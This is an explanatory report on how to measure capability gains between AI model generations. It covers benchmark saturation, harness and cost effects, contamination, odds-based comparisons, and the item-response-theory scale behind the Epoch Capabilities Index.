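# Measuring capability gains between AI model generations, and deciding which near-term capabilities matter most for policy

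## What counts as a new generation and as a capability gain

Measuring a capability gain means finding out how much more a new AI model can do than the one before it. Governments, developers and outside researchers need this information to decide which safeguards a model needs, what to test next and whether existing rules still fit. They cannot investigate every new ability at once, so they also have to decide which ones to examine first. Most of this work concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A model's capability is what it can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, as distinct from what people use it for.

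### How a model is made, used and tested

In pretraining, a developer splits a very large body of text and code into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through a neural network, and adjusts the network to better predict the next token. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and each success makes the behaviour behind it more likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes the view that post-training draws out abilities already latent in the base model.

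After training, a model's performance still depends on how much computation it gets for each question and on its harness, the software around it: prompts, tools such as web search, memory, and limits on time or money. A "reasoning" model uses the computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and on hard problems more steps tend to help. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, counts pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use and the harness as four ways to improve a model, and a developer can push each of them separately. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. A test score therefore measures the model together with its harness and the computation it was given. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put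 into getting a model's best performance, so two teams that test the same model with unequal effort can get quite different scores.

The usual test of a capability gain is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. Once the top models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. That tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

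Even an unsaturated benchmark gives only an estimate, because it samples a limited number of tasks and the model may do better or worse on another run. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the score. A method for making 90% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value about nine times in ten. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, though public comparisons can usually cover only those that developers have released.

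### Why the version number is a poor unit

A "generation" is a major release in a developer's line of models. For OpenAI's early GPT models, each new whole number meant roughly a hundred times more training compute (the arithmetic that goes into a training run), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 broke this pattern, as it very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

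The reason is post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models, introduced around then, let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. These figures cover only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

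The name is also a commercial choice. GPT-4.5 was likely an earlier attempt at GPT-5, and Wildeford reports a rumour that OpenAI also considered giving that name to the reasoning models o1 and o3. One name can cover several systems. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes GPT-5 as a family of systems with a router that switches between them depending on the question. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick's complaint about the result: on one ranking, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort came top, while GPT-5 at minimal effort came below the older GPT-4.1. In November 2026, OpenAI used the number 6.2 for two models, Astra and Sol (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and a week later it added a version of Sol tuned for ChatGPT's Chat tab (Levytam 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*).

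How little the numbering says about the size of a gain is easiest to see on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that draws on many benchmarks together. Epoch AI gives these values for OpenAI's main releases from August 2025 to April 2026:

| Model | Release date | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.8 | 147.2–156.2 |
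| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 | 151.2–160.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–163.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 |

GPT-5.1 showed no detectable gain on the index, but GPT-5.5 scored 8.6 points above GPT-5 within the same "generation". The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was smaller, even though the whole number changed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Astra at 166 in September 2026 and Sol at 162.

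The table also shows that the pace of releases has not slowed. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* traces the GPT-6 line from Astra in September 2026 to GPT-6.1 Sol a few weeks later, and GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November. With several companies releasing at this rate, no model leads for long. GPT-4 topped the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the figure can reflect both GPT-4's exceptional lead at launch and the much fiercer competition since. The count also treats any rise in the top estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. Some of those changes fall within the confidence intervals, so a stricter rule would lengthen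 several models' time at the top.

The top model on a public list may not be the best model in existence. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's own chart of its base models, in which one point represents an internal model. Anyone making a claim about "the frontier" should say whether it includes unreleased models.

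### Was GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4?

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and much of the press passed judgment within days. *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, Financial Times, 2025) called it underwhelming and a sign of slowing progress. The computer scientist David Bader said in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) that improvements were "not as dramatic as those first couple of releases". Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that the earlier leaps came from bigger models and more pretraining text. In his account, the returns to size diminished after GPT-4, so companies turned to post-training, which produced narrower gains.

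New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. When the newsletter Obsolete asked for examples, the article's writer named two. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 only a few points more. On HumanEval, the scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replies that saturation makes smaller gains inevitable. That is clearly true of MMLU, where GPT-4 gained 42 points and left only 14 for any successor. The result on HumanEval depends on the measure. GPT-5's gain was much smaller in percentage points, 26 against 67. But GPT-4 cut the share of failed problems from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, while GPT-5 cut it from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five.

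Epoch AI tried to avoid the ceiling by using different tests for each step. It chose benchmarks that were widely cited in each period, particularly ones on which the earlier model struggled, and found large improvements both times. This is evidence against the claim that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4, but it doesn't show which step was larger. A twenty-point gain on one test isn't comparable to a twenty-point gain on another, and choosing tests the older model did badly on leaves room for a large gain. Epoch calls its approach naive and its choice of benchmarks subjective. For three of the tests, it had to use later versions of GPT-4 instead of the original, which if anything understates GPT-5's improvement.

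One measure that covers all three models is the time horizon estimated by the research group METR. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Using the estimates available at the time, Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's horizon at 50% success was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The later gain was smaller, but the uncertainty is larger than the difference. METR's central estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range that Wildeford gives as 1 to 4.5 hours. Compared with about five minutes for GPT-4, that range implies a gain of 12 to 54 times, which includes the earlier gain of 36 times.

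The two steps may have been roughly comparable, but GPT-4 amazed people and GPT-5 disappointed them. Obsolete attributes the difference to what people compared each model with. They judged GPT-5 against rival models a few months old, but GPT-4 against much older technology. GPT-3 dated from 34 months earlier, and even the first ChatGPT ran on a model that was nearly a year behind the state of the art. The ECI values fit this account. GPT-5 scored about 21 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o but about three points above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before, so a user who had followed every release saw only the smaller gain.

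Obsolete's own head-to-head comparisons show a rise from 2.8% to 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, and from 9.3% to nearly 97% on a set of hard mathematics problems. These figures need some care because the baselines, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, are both newer than the original GPT-4, and the higher mathematics score comes from the more expensive GPT-5 Pro. The newsletter also concedes that GPT-5 might represent a relative slowdown, and that some earlier gains opened up entirely new uses in a way that later ones may not. For example, GPT-3's successors could follow instructions, which the original model could barely do.

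The argument about compute is harder to settle. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, as saying that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute and that GPT-5 was not. On this view, GPT-5 cannot show that scaling has stopped working, because OpenAI did not scale up pretraining. Newport could fairly answer that OpenAI's turn away from scaling was evidence that it had stopped working. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's later figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Newport therefore described the period well, but the slowdown story turned out to be a poor forecast of what further pretraining could achieve.

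The dispute quickly reached policymakers. According to Obsolete, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, declared two days after the launch that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and shortly afterwards Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. This sequence suggests that a hasty reading of one product launch can feature in arguments about export controls, though it does not prove that one event led to the other.

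### Distance, speed and effect

Much of the confusion in August 2025 came from treating three questions as one: how far apart two models are in capability, how fast the frontier is moving, and what effect the difference between the models has on the world.

Measuring the distance between two models requires two named systems, with their settings, and a common measure. Measuring the speed of progress also requires dates, and it can rank the same steps differently. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, time horizon grew 36-fold in 34 months, or one doubling every 6.6 months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it grew 25-fold in 29 months, or one doubling every 6.2 months. The second step was smaller, but the pace was, if anything, slightly quicker.

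Frequent changes in which model leads mostly show that several companies are close in capability, not how fast capabilities are improving. The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A model typically leads for seven weeks, and the frontier rises by about two points in that time. That is much smaller than the confidence interval for GPT-5 alone, which is nine points wide.

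A model's effect on the world depends on its price, reliability and availability as well as its ability. Wildeford thought GPT-5 was an incremental step in intelligence but a large one for ordinary users, because it was faster, easier to use and made fewer things up. He put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, about 98% of them on the free version. By contrast, Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not hear many companies saying the models of 2025 were much more useful to them, whatever the benchmarks showed. A model can also have effects before the public can use it. Anthropic gave partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest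 monthly total before that model.

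## Comparing two models on the same test

The most direct way to measure the distance between two models is to give both the same test under the same conditions. A careful comparison has five steps:

1. Choose a test on which neither model scores close to 0% or 100%.
2. Fix the harness, the reasoning effort, the tools and the budget.
3. Run both models on the same items, several times each.
4. On every item, subtract the older model's average score from the newer model's.
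5. Average these differences and give the result with a confidence interval.

The first step rules out saturated tests, and also tests that are too hard for both models. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to show how precision falls near the top of the scale. A score of 50% fixes a model's place on the ECI to within 0.75 points either way, but a score of 95% only to within 4 points. According to the post, the exact numbers depend on a very simplified model of the noise.

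The fourth step, pairing the results, removes noise that the two models share. Some items are hard for almost every model, and the luck of which items ended up in the test affects both scores. If $a$ and $b$ are the two models' scores on an item, and the test has $n$ items, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{n}$$

The more often the models succeed and fail on the same items, the larger the covariance and the narrower the confidence interval. Someone who has only two published averages can't calculate the covariance and will usually overstate the uncertainty. The repeated runs show how much a model's score varies from one attempt to the next.

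### Three ways to state a gain

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested four OpenAI releases on 615 questions from business school cases. In one question, the model has to advise a hospital on whether to promote a division chief who is an excellent clinician but a poor collaborator. For each question, the model reads the case and answers in a single turn, without tools. The same second model then marks every answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution. Partial-credit scoring gives the share of the checklist that an answer satisfies, while complete-answer scoring counts only answers that satisfy all of it.

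| Model | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |

There are three common ways to state the gain from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4. The simplest is to subtract the older model's success percentage from the newer model's. The second is the relative fall in the error rate, which is the share of the older model's failures that the newer model eliminates. The third is the odds ratio. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, or successes per failure. For complete answers, GPT-4 Turbo's odds were 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, and GPT-5.4's were 0.476/0.524, or 0.91, so the odds ratio is about 6.

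| Way of stating the gain | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 23.3 | 34.4 |
| Fall in error rate | 65% | 40% |
| Ratio of odds | 3.8 | 6.0 |

The gain on complete answers is larger when measured in percentage points or odds, but the gain on partial credit is larger when measured by error rate. All three measures are valid, but a headline that gives only one can make the same result look bigger or smaller. Error rates are useful to someone who has to catch the remaining mistakes. Odds are useful for comparing gains that start from different levels, because a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more in odds than a rise from 50% to 55%. Odds ratios can also be multiplied across releases. The three steps in complete answers have odds ratios of about 3.15, 1.81 and 1.05, which multiply to the overall ratio of 6.

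The 3.8 for partial credit is only illustrative. Odds describe something that either happens or doesn't, such as a model giving a complete answer. An average partial credit of 87.2% could mean that every answer satisfied about 87% of its checklist, or that 87% of the answers were perfect and most of the rest earned no credit. The odds of 6.8 to 1 computed from that average don't describe any single event, so the ratio has no clear meaning.

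The size of a gain also depends on how many items the test's designer included at each level of difficulty, and using odds doesn't correct for this. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a 20-point jump on FrontierMath's 300 problems. The new model may be much better at mathematics in general, or it may have gained one skill that 60 similar problems all required. To find out which, someone has to look at the problems it newly solved.

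The smallest gain in Patel and colleagues' results is well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 gave complete answers to 1.1 percentage points more of the questions than GPT-5 did, but the margin of error on that difference is about 5.6 points either way if we treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the margin, to about 3.5 points if their outcomes differed on one question in five, but that is still three times the gain. The published confidence intervals are probably also a little too narrow, because Patel and colleagues calculated them as if the 615 questions were independent. The questions come from only 238 cases, and those about the same case tend to be similarly hard, with an estimated correlation of 0.22. A standard correction would make the intervals about a sixth wider. The overall gain since GPT-4 Turbo is far larger than any of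 these margins.

Patel and colleagues say gains naturally slow as scores approach the ceiling. That makes sense for partial credit, but 47.6% is far below 100%. The practical ceiling may be lower. About 6% of the checklist points earned no credit from any of three leading models, and an answer that misses even one point doesn't count as complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much larger Claude Fable 5 also finished close to 50%. The models may have reached a limit in this kind of work, or the checklists may include points that no sensible answer would cover. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

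### Different gains for different skills

An average over many questions can hide large differences between skills. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave six versions of Google's Gemini 428 items in nine subtests, mostly modelled on a standard human intelligence test. They then fitted a statistical model of the log-odds of a correct answer:

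$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta_{\text{version}}+u_{\text{subtest}}+v_{\text{item}}$$

The terms $u$ and $v$ account for how hard each subtest and item is, so $\beta$ is a given version's advantage over the oldest one, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ratio of their odds of answering the same item correctly is $e^{\beta}$, which was 1.68 for 1.5 Pro, 5.44 for 2.5 Flash, 10.2 for 2.5 Pro, 32.0 for 3.0 Flash and 51.9 for 3.1 Pro.

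Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the gains grew progressively larger, but the ratios grow quickly mainly because each one is relative to the same older model. Comparing each version with the previous one of its own type shows the odds rising by a factor of five or six per generation, with no sign of acceleration. The odds rose by a factor of 5.4 from 1.5 Flash to 2.5 Flash, and 5.9 from 2.5 Flash to 3.0 Flash. For the Pro versions, the factors were 6.1 and then 5.1.

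The subtest scores imply that overall accuracy rose from about 66% to 95%, which is an odds ratio of only about 9. The fitted odds ratio of 51.9 is larger because it applies to a single item, whereas averaging over items of very different difficulty pulls the ratio towards 1. Comparing Gemini's 52 with the 6 for OpenAI's models therefore doesn't show that Gemini improved more.

Some of the subtests improved much more than others:

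| Skill | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2% | 87.2% | 97.4% |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 30.8% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1% | 53.1% | 79.6% |

The paper's abstract describes the ability to organise visual information as "largely stagnant". That fits the last row up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the 26-point rise afterwards. The picture versions of the algebra puzzles lagged behind the word versions and then caught up completely, so the unevenness looks more like a difference in timing than a fixed limit. The tests are small, though. The missing-object subtest has 49 items, so each one is worth about two points. Gemini 3.0 Flash also scored 100% on all four working-memory subtests, so they couldn't register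 any improvement in 3.1 Pro.

### Same model, different harness

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme example of how much the harness can matter. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

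With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested six levels of reasoning effort with each. The table shows the scores and the total cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars:

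| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness, but more effort didn't always help, since Astra scored higher with no effort than with low effort. Effort made almost no difference with the Adapter because every score was already close to the highest possible.

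The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the 99.9% next to 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI says it tested Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world performance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that the comparison spread widely without that caveat, including in TNW's own coverage. With the same harness, the gain is about 55 points instead of 92, which is still huge but more than a third smaller.

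The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same simple interface, and the Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. A government that wants to know what Astra can do at its best should look at the Adapter score. But to work out how much of the progress came from the model and how much from the harness, it would also need Sol's score with the Adapter, which neither ARC Prize's report nor OpenAI's table gives. The older model might have gained just as much from keeping its reasoning, or it might not have been able to use it.

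OpenAI's table has smaller differences of the same kind. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Astra received an extra message telling it to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary files, although OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the test. Each score in the table is the model's highest at any effort level. Taking the best of several runs tends to overstate a model's usual performance, especially for a model with more settings to try.

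### Faulty items and familiar items

Even with the same harness, a test can mismeasure both models if its items are faulty. An answer key may be wrong, or a program that checks the answers may reject correct work. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath for this reason, and OpenAI's launch table uses the corrected second version, where Astra scored 97.6% and Sol 83.0% on Tier 4. Scores from before and after the correction come from different tests, so a fair comparison requires rerunning the older model or using only the unchanged items. OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, two sets of software-repair tasks, for faulty items.

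How much faulty test items distort a comparison depends on how you state the gain. Suppose that 10% of a test's items reject every correct answer, and that two models can actually solve 90% and 99% of the problems. They will score 81% and 89.1%. The measured gain is 8.1 percentage points, only slightly below the true gain of 9. But the newer model really makes 90% fewer errors than the older one, and the test shows only 43% fewer. Faulty items therefore do the most harm near the top of the scale, where they account for most of the remaining failures. An audit that examines only the items models fail will not find the opposite fault, where the checker accepts wrong answers.

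Another problem is contamination, where a model's training data may include the test items or their solutions. This can distort the measured gain as well as the scores, because a newer model's training data usually runs to a later date and is more likely to include published solutions. A good check is to test both models on items published after both models' training data ends.

OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Citing concerns that the models had been exposed to historical vulnerabilities, it built a second set from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026:

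| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

Both models did far worse on the new set. They may have memorised the old one, or the new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Either way, the original scores were a poor guide to how well either model handles fresh vulnerabilities. The gap between the models was 33.5 points on the new set, compared with 21.5 on the original, where Astra had hit the test's ceiling and part of its lead was hidden.

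Contamination is harder to check for without new items. Patel and colleagues searched five large public collections of training text and found no copies of their business cases, but OpenAI's training data is not public. The study's results allow an indirect check, because some cases concern real companies and others invented ones. If the newer models had improved mostly by training on more text about real companies, their gains should have been larger on those cases, but the gains were almost identical, at 23.4 points for real companies and 23.0 for invented ones. In finance, however, three leading models averaged 85.9% on real companies and 70.9% on invented ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the real companies' accounts from public filings.

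### Performance against cost

Two models can use very different amounts of computation on the same test. Patel and colleagues turned reasoning on for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 didn't support it. This compares the models roughly as customers would use them, but not at equal computation. Reasoning can't explain most of the gain in partial credit, however, because 16.8 of the 23.3 points came between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1.

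Whether unequal spending makes a comparison misleading depends on how much more spending would improve performance. METR (2026) observes that a raw score is fine if spending beyond a reasonable amount hardly changes performance. If performance keeps rising, one score is not enough. Suppose an older model solves 50% of the tasks at $1 each and 55% at $10, while a newer model solves 45% at $1 and 75% at $10. Publishing only one of these results would mislead some readers, because the newer model is five points worse at the lower budget and 20 points better at the higher one.

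The remedy is to run each model at several budgets and plot its score against the cost per task. The vertical distance between the two curves is the gain in performance at a given budget, and the horizontal distance is the saving at a given score. METR defines the second measure as the lowest expenditure at which a model reaches a target score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score. If every new generation made the same performance cheaper by a constant factor, its curve would be the old one shifted to the left on a logarithmic cost axis, and one number would describe the whole improvement. No single number can describe it when the curves cross, as in the example above.

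The horizontal axis should show actual spending, because the effort setting is a poor substitute. In ARC Prize's results with the Standard harness, maximum effort was both the cheapest setting and the best. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that understands a game sooner may need fewer turns to finish it. Running time is another useful measure. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% in roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% in roughly 75. Astra was both better and faster, so a reader doesn't have to weigh score against speed.

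Which part of the curve matters depends on the decision. Someone worried about a well-funded attacker should look at the best performance available at any price, while someone interested in what millions of ordinary users will get should look at performance at low cost. METR's headline time horizons suit the first purpose, because they are meant to show the best performance a model can attain regardless of cost, as the philosopher Toby Ord reports.

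Some of the measured progress may therefore come from spending more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this with METR's data by capping the spending per task at a fraction of the human cost. Even at one thirty-second of that cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. So the upward trend does not seem to depend on ever-larger budgets, although a comparison between two models still can. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon" to identify when an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR applied it only to GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus, and newer models may well have different costs.

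## Putting models that took different tests on one scale

Giving two models the same test works well if they were released a few months apart but not several years apart, because testers drop a benchmark once the top models saturate it, and its replacement is usually far too hard for older models. Three mathematics benchmarks in Epoch AI's data show the problem. GSM8K has school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath (here the easier tiers, before the correction) has much harder ones.

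| Model | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| Llama 2-70B (July 2023) | 70% | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | – |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, medium effort (August 2025) | – | 87% | 25% |

Mock AIME is the only test that both GPT-4 and GPT-5 took. It shows clearly which model is better, but not by how much, because a model that scores 1% may be slightly too weak for the test or far too weak. Models that took two neighbouring tests make it possible to estimate the gap. o3-mini scored 77% on Mock AIME and 11% on FrontierMath, which shows roughly how much harder FrontierMath is and helps to place models that took only one of the two tests on the same scale.

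### The equation behind the scale

Education researchers faced the same problem with students who had sat different exams, and developed item response theory to solve it. The theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The ECI uses the same equation.

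They start from a simple assumption. A model scores about 0% on a benchmark that is far too hard for it and about 100% on one that is far too easy, and in between its score rises roughly in line with its capability. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, joins these three stretches smoothly:

$$\text{expected score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 has an expected score of $\sigma(-2)$, or 12%. The expected score rises to 50% at a capability of 150 and 88% at 160.

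The equation is easier to interpret in odds. If $p$ is the expected score, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)$$

so each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor, $e^{\alpha_b}$. With a slope of 0.2, ten points multiply them by $e^2$, or about 7.4. This is the sense in which the scale is linear.

The slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near that difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a much wider range.

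### How overlapping models link the tests

Suppose two tests, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.2. An old model took only X and scored 50%, while a new model took only Y and scored 50%. A third model took both and scored 88% on X and 12% on Y. By the equation, the third model's capability is 10 points above the difficulty of X and 10 points below the difficulty of Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X. The new model is therefore 20 points more capable than the old one.

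A single link like this is fragile. If the third model had seen some of X's answers in training and would have scored 73% without them, it would be only 5 points above X. The true gap between the old and new models would then be 15 points, and the contaminated score would have overstated it by a third.

Real scales rely on many links at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. A computer adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to connect the tests. The estimated capability of the best models rises steadily over time, even though the calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute and so doesn't assume that newer models are better.

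The scores alone can't fix the numbers on the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences unchanged, and so all the predictions too. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes nothing. Someone has to choose two values, just as the Celsius scale needed a freezing point and a boiling point. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues fixed the slope and difficulty of one benchmark instead, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4 at 1.60. Converting their GPT-4 value to the ECI's units gives

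$$130+20\times\frac{1.60-1.81}{2.65-1.81}=125$$

The ECI itself, with newer data, puts GPT-4 at 126.2. The numbers on either scale mean nothing by themselves. Only differences between models do.

### What the Bayesian version adds

Ho and colleagues' method finds one best value for each quantity. The current ECI instead uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values and the probability of each. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the model's score, along with a 90% credible interval. If the equation and its other assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the model's true position is inside the interval.

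The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes less noise in scores close to 0% or 100%. Extreme scores are still less informative, as on FrontierMath's Tier 4, because the curve is flat there. On the invented benchmark above, noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at a score of 50% would shrink to 2.8 at 98%, but the uncertainty in the capability estimate would grow from about 2 points to about 7. This is why Epoch AI only includes a model if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for things like guessing.

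Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are the anchors that define the scale, so their scores have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to theirs. This makes the intervals much narrower for models close to an anchor. An earlier ECI table gave GPT-5.1 an interval of nine points, from 147.2 to 156.2. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the interval is about two points wide, from 148.6 to 150.8. The estimate barely changed, and GPT-5.1 still shows no detectable gain over GPT-5.

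Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally capable. If a benchmark is slightly easier than estimated, the error shifts the capability estimates of every model that took it in the same direction. The proper method is to subtract one model's capability from the other's in each plausible solution and look at the spread of the differences. Published intervals alone don't allow this unless one of the models is an anchor.

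### Reading the gaps between generations

GPT-5 is an anchor, so its gap to GPT-4 is easy to read. GPT-4 has an interval of 120.8 to 130.1, so the gap is 23.8 points, with a range of about 20 to 29. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was 166:

| Step | Gap in ECI | Time between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 29 months | about 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | about 16 | 13 months | about 15 |

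The second step was smaller but took less than half the time. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the first step would multiply a model's odds by about 117 and the second by about 25. The index starts in 2023, and scores for earlier models, including GPT-3, are too sparse, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4.

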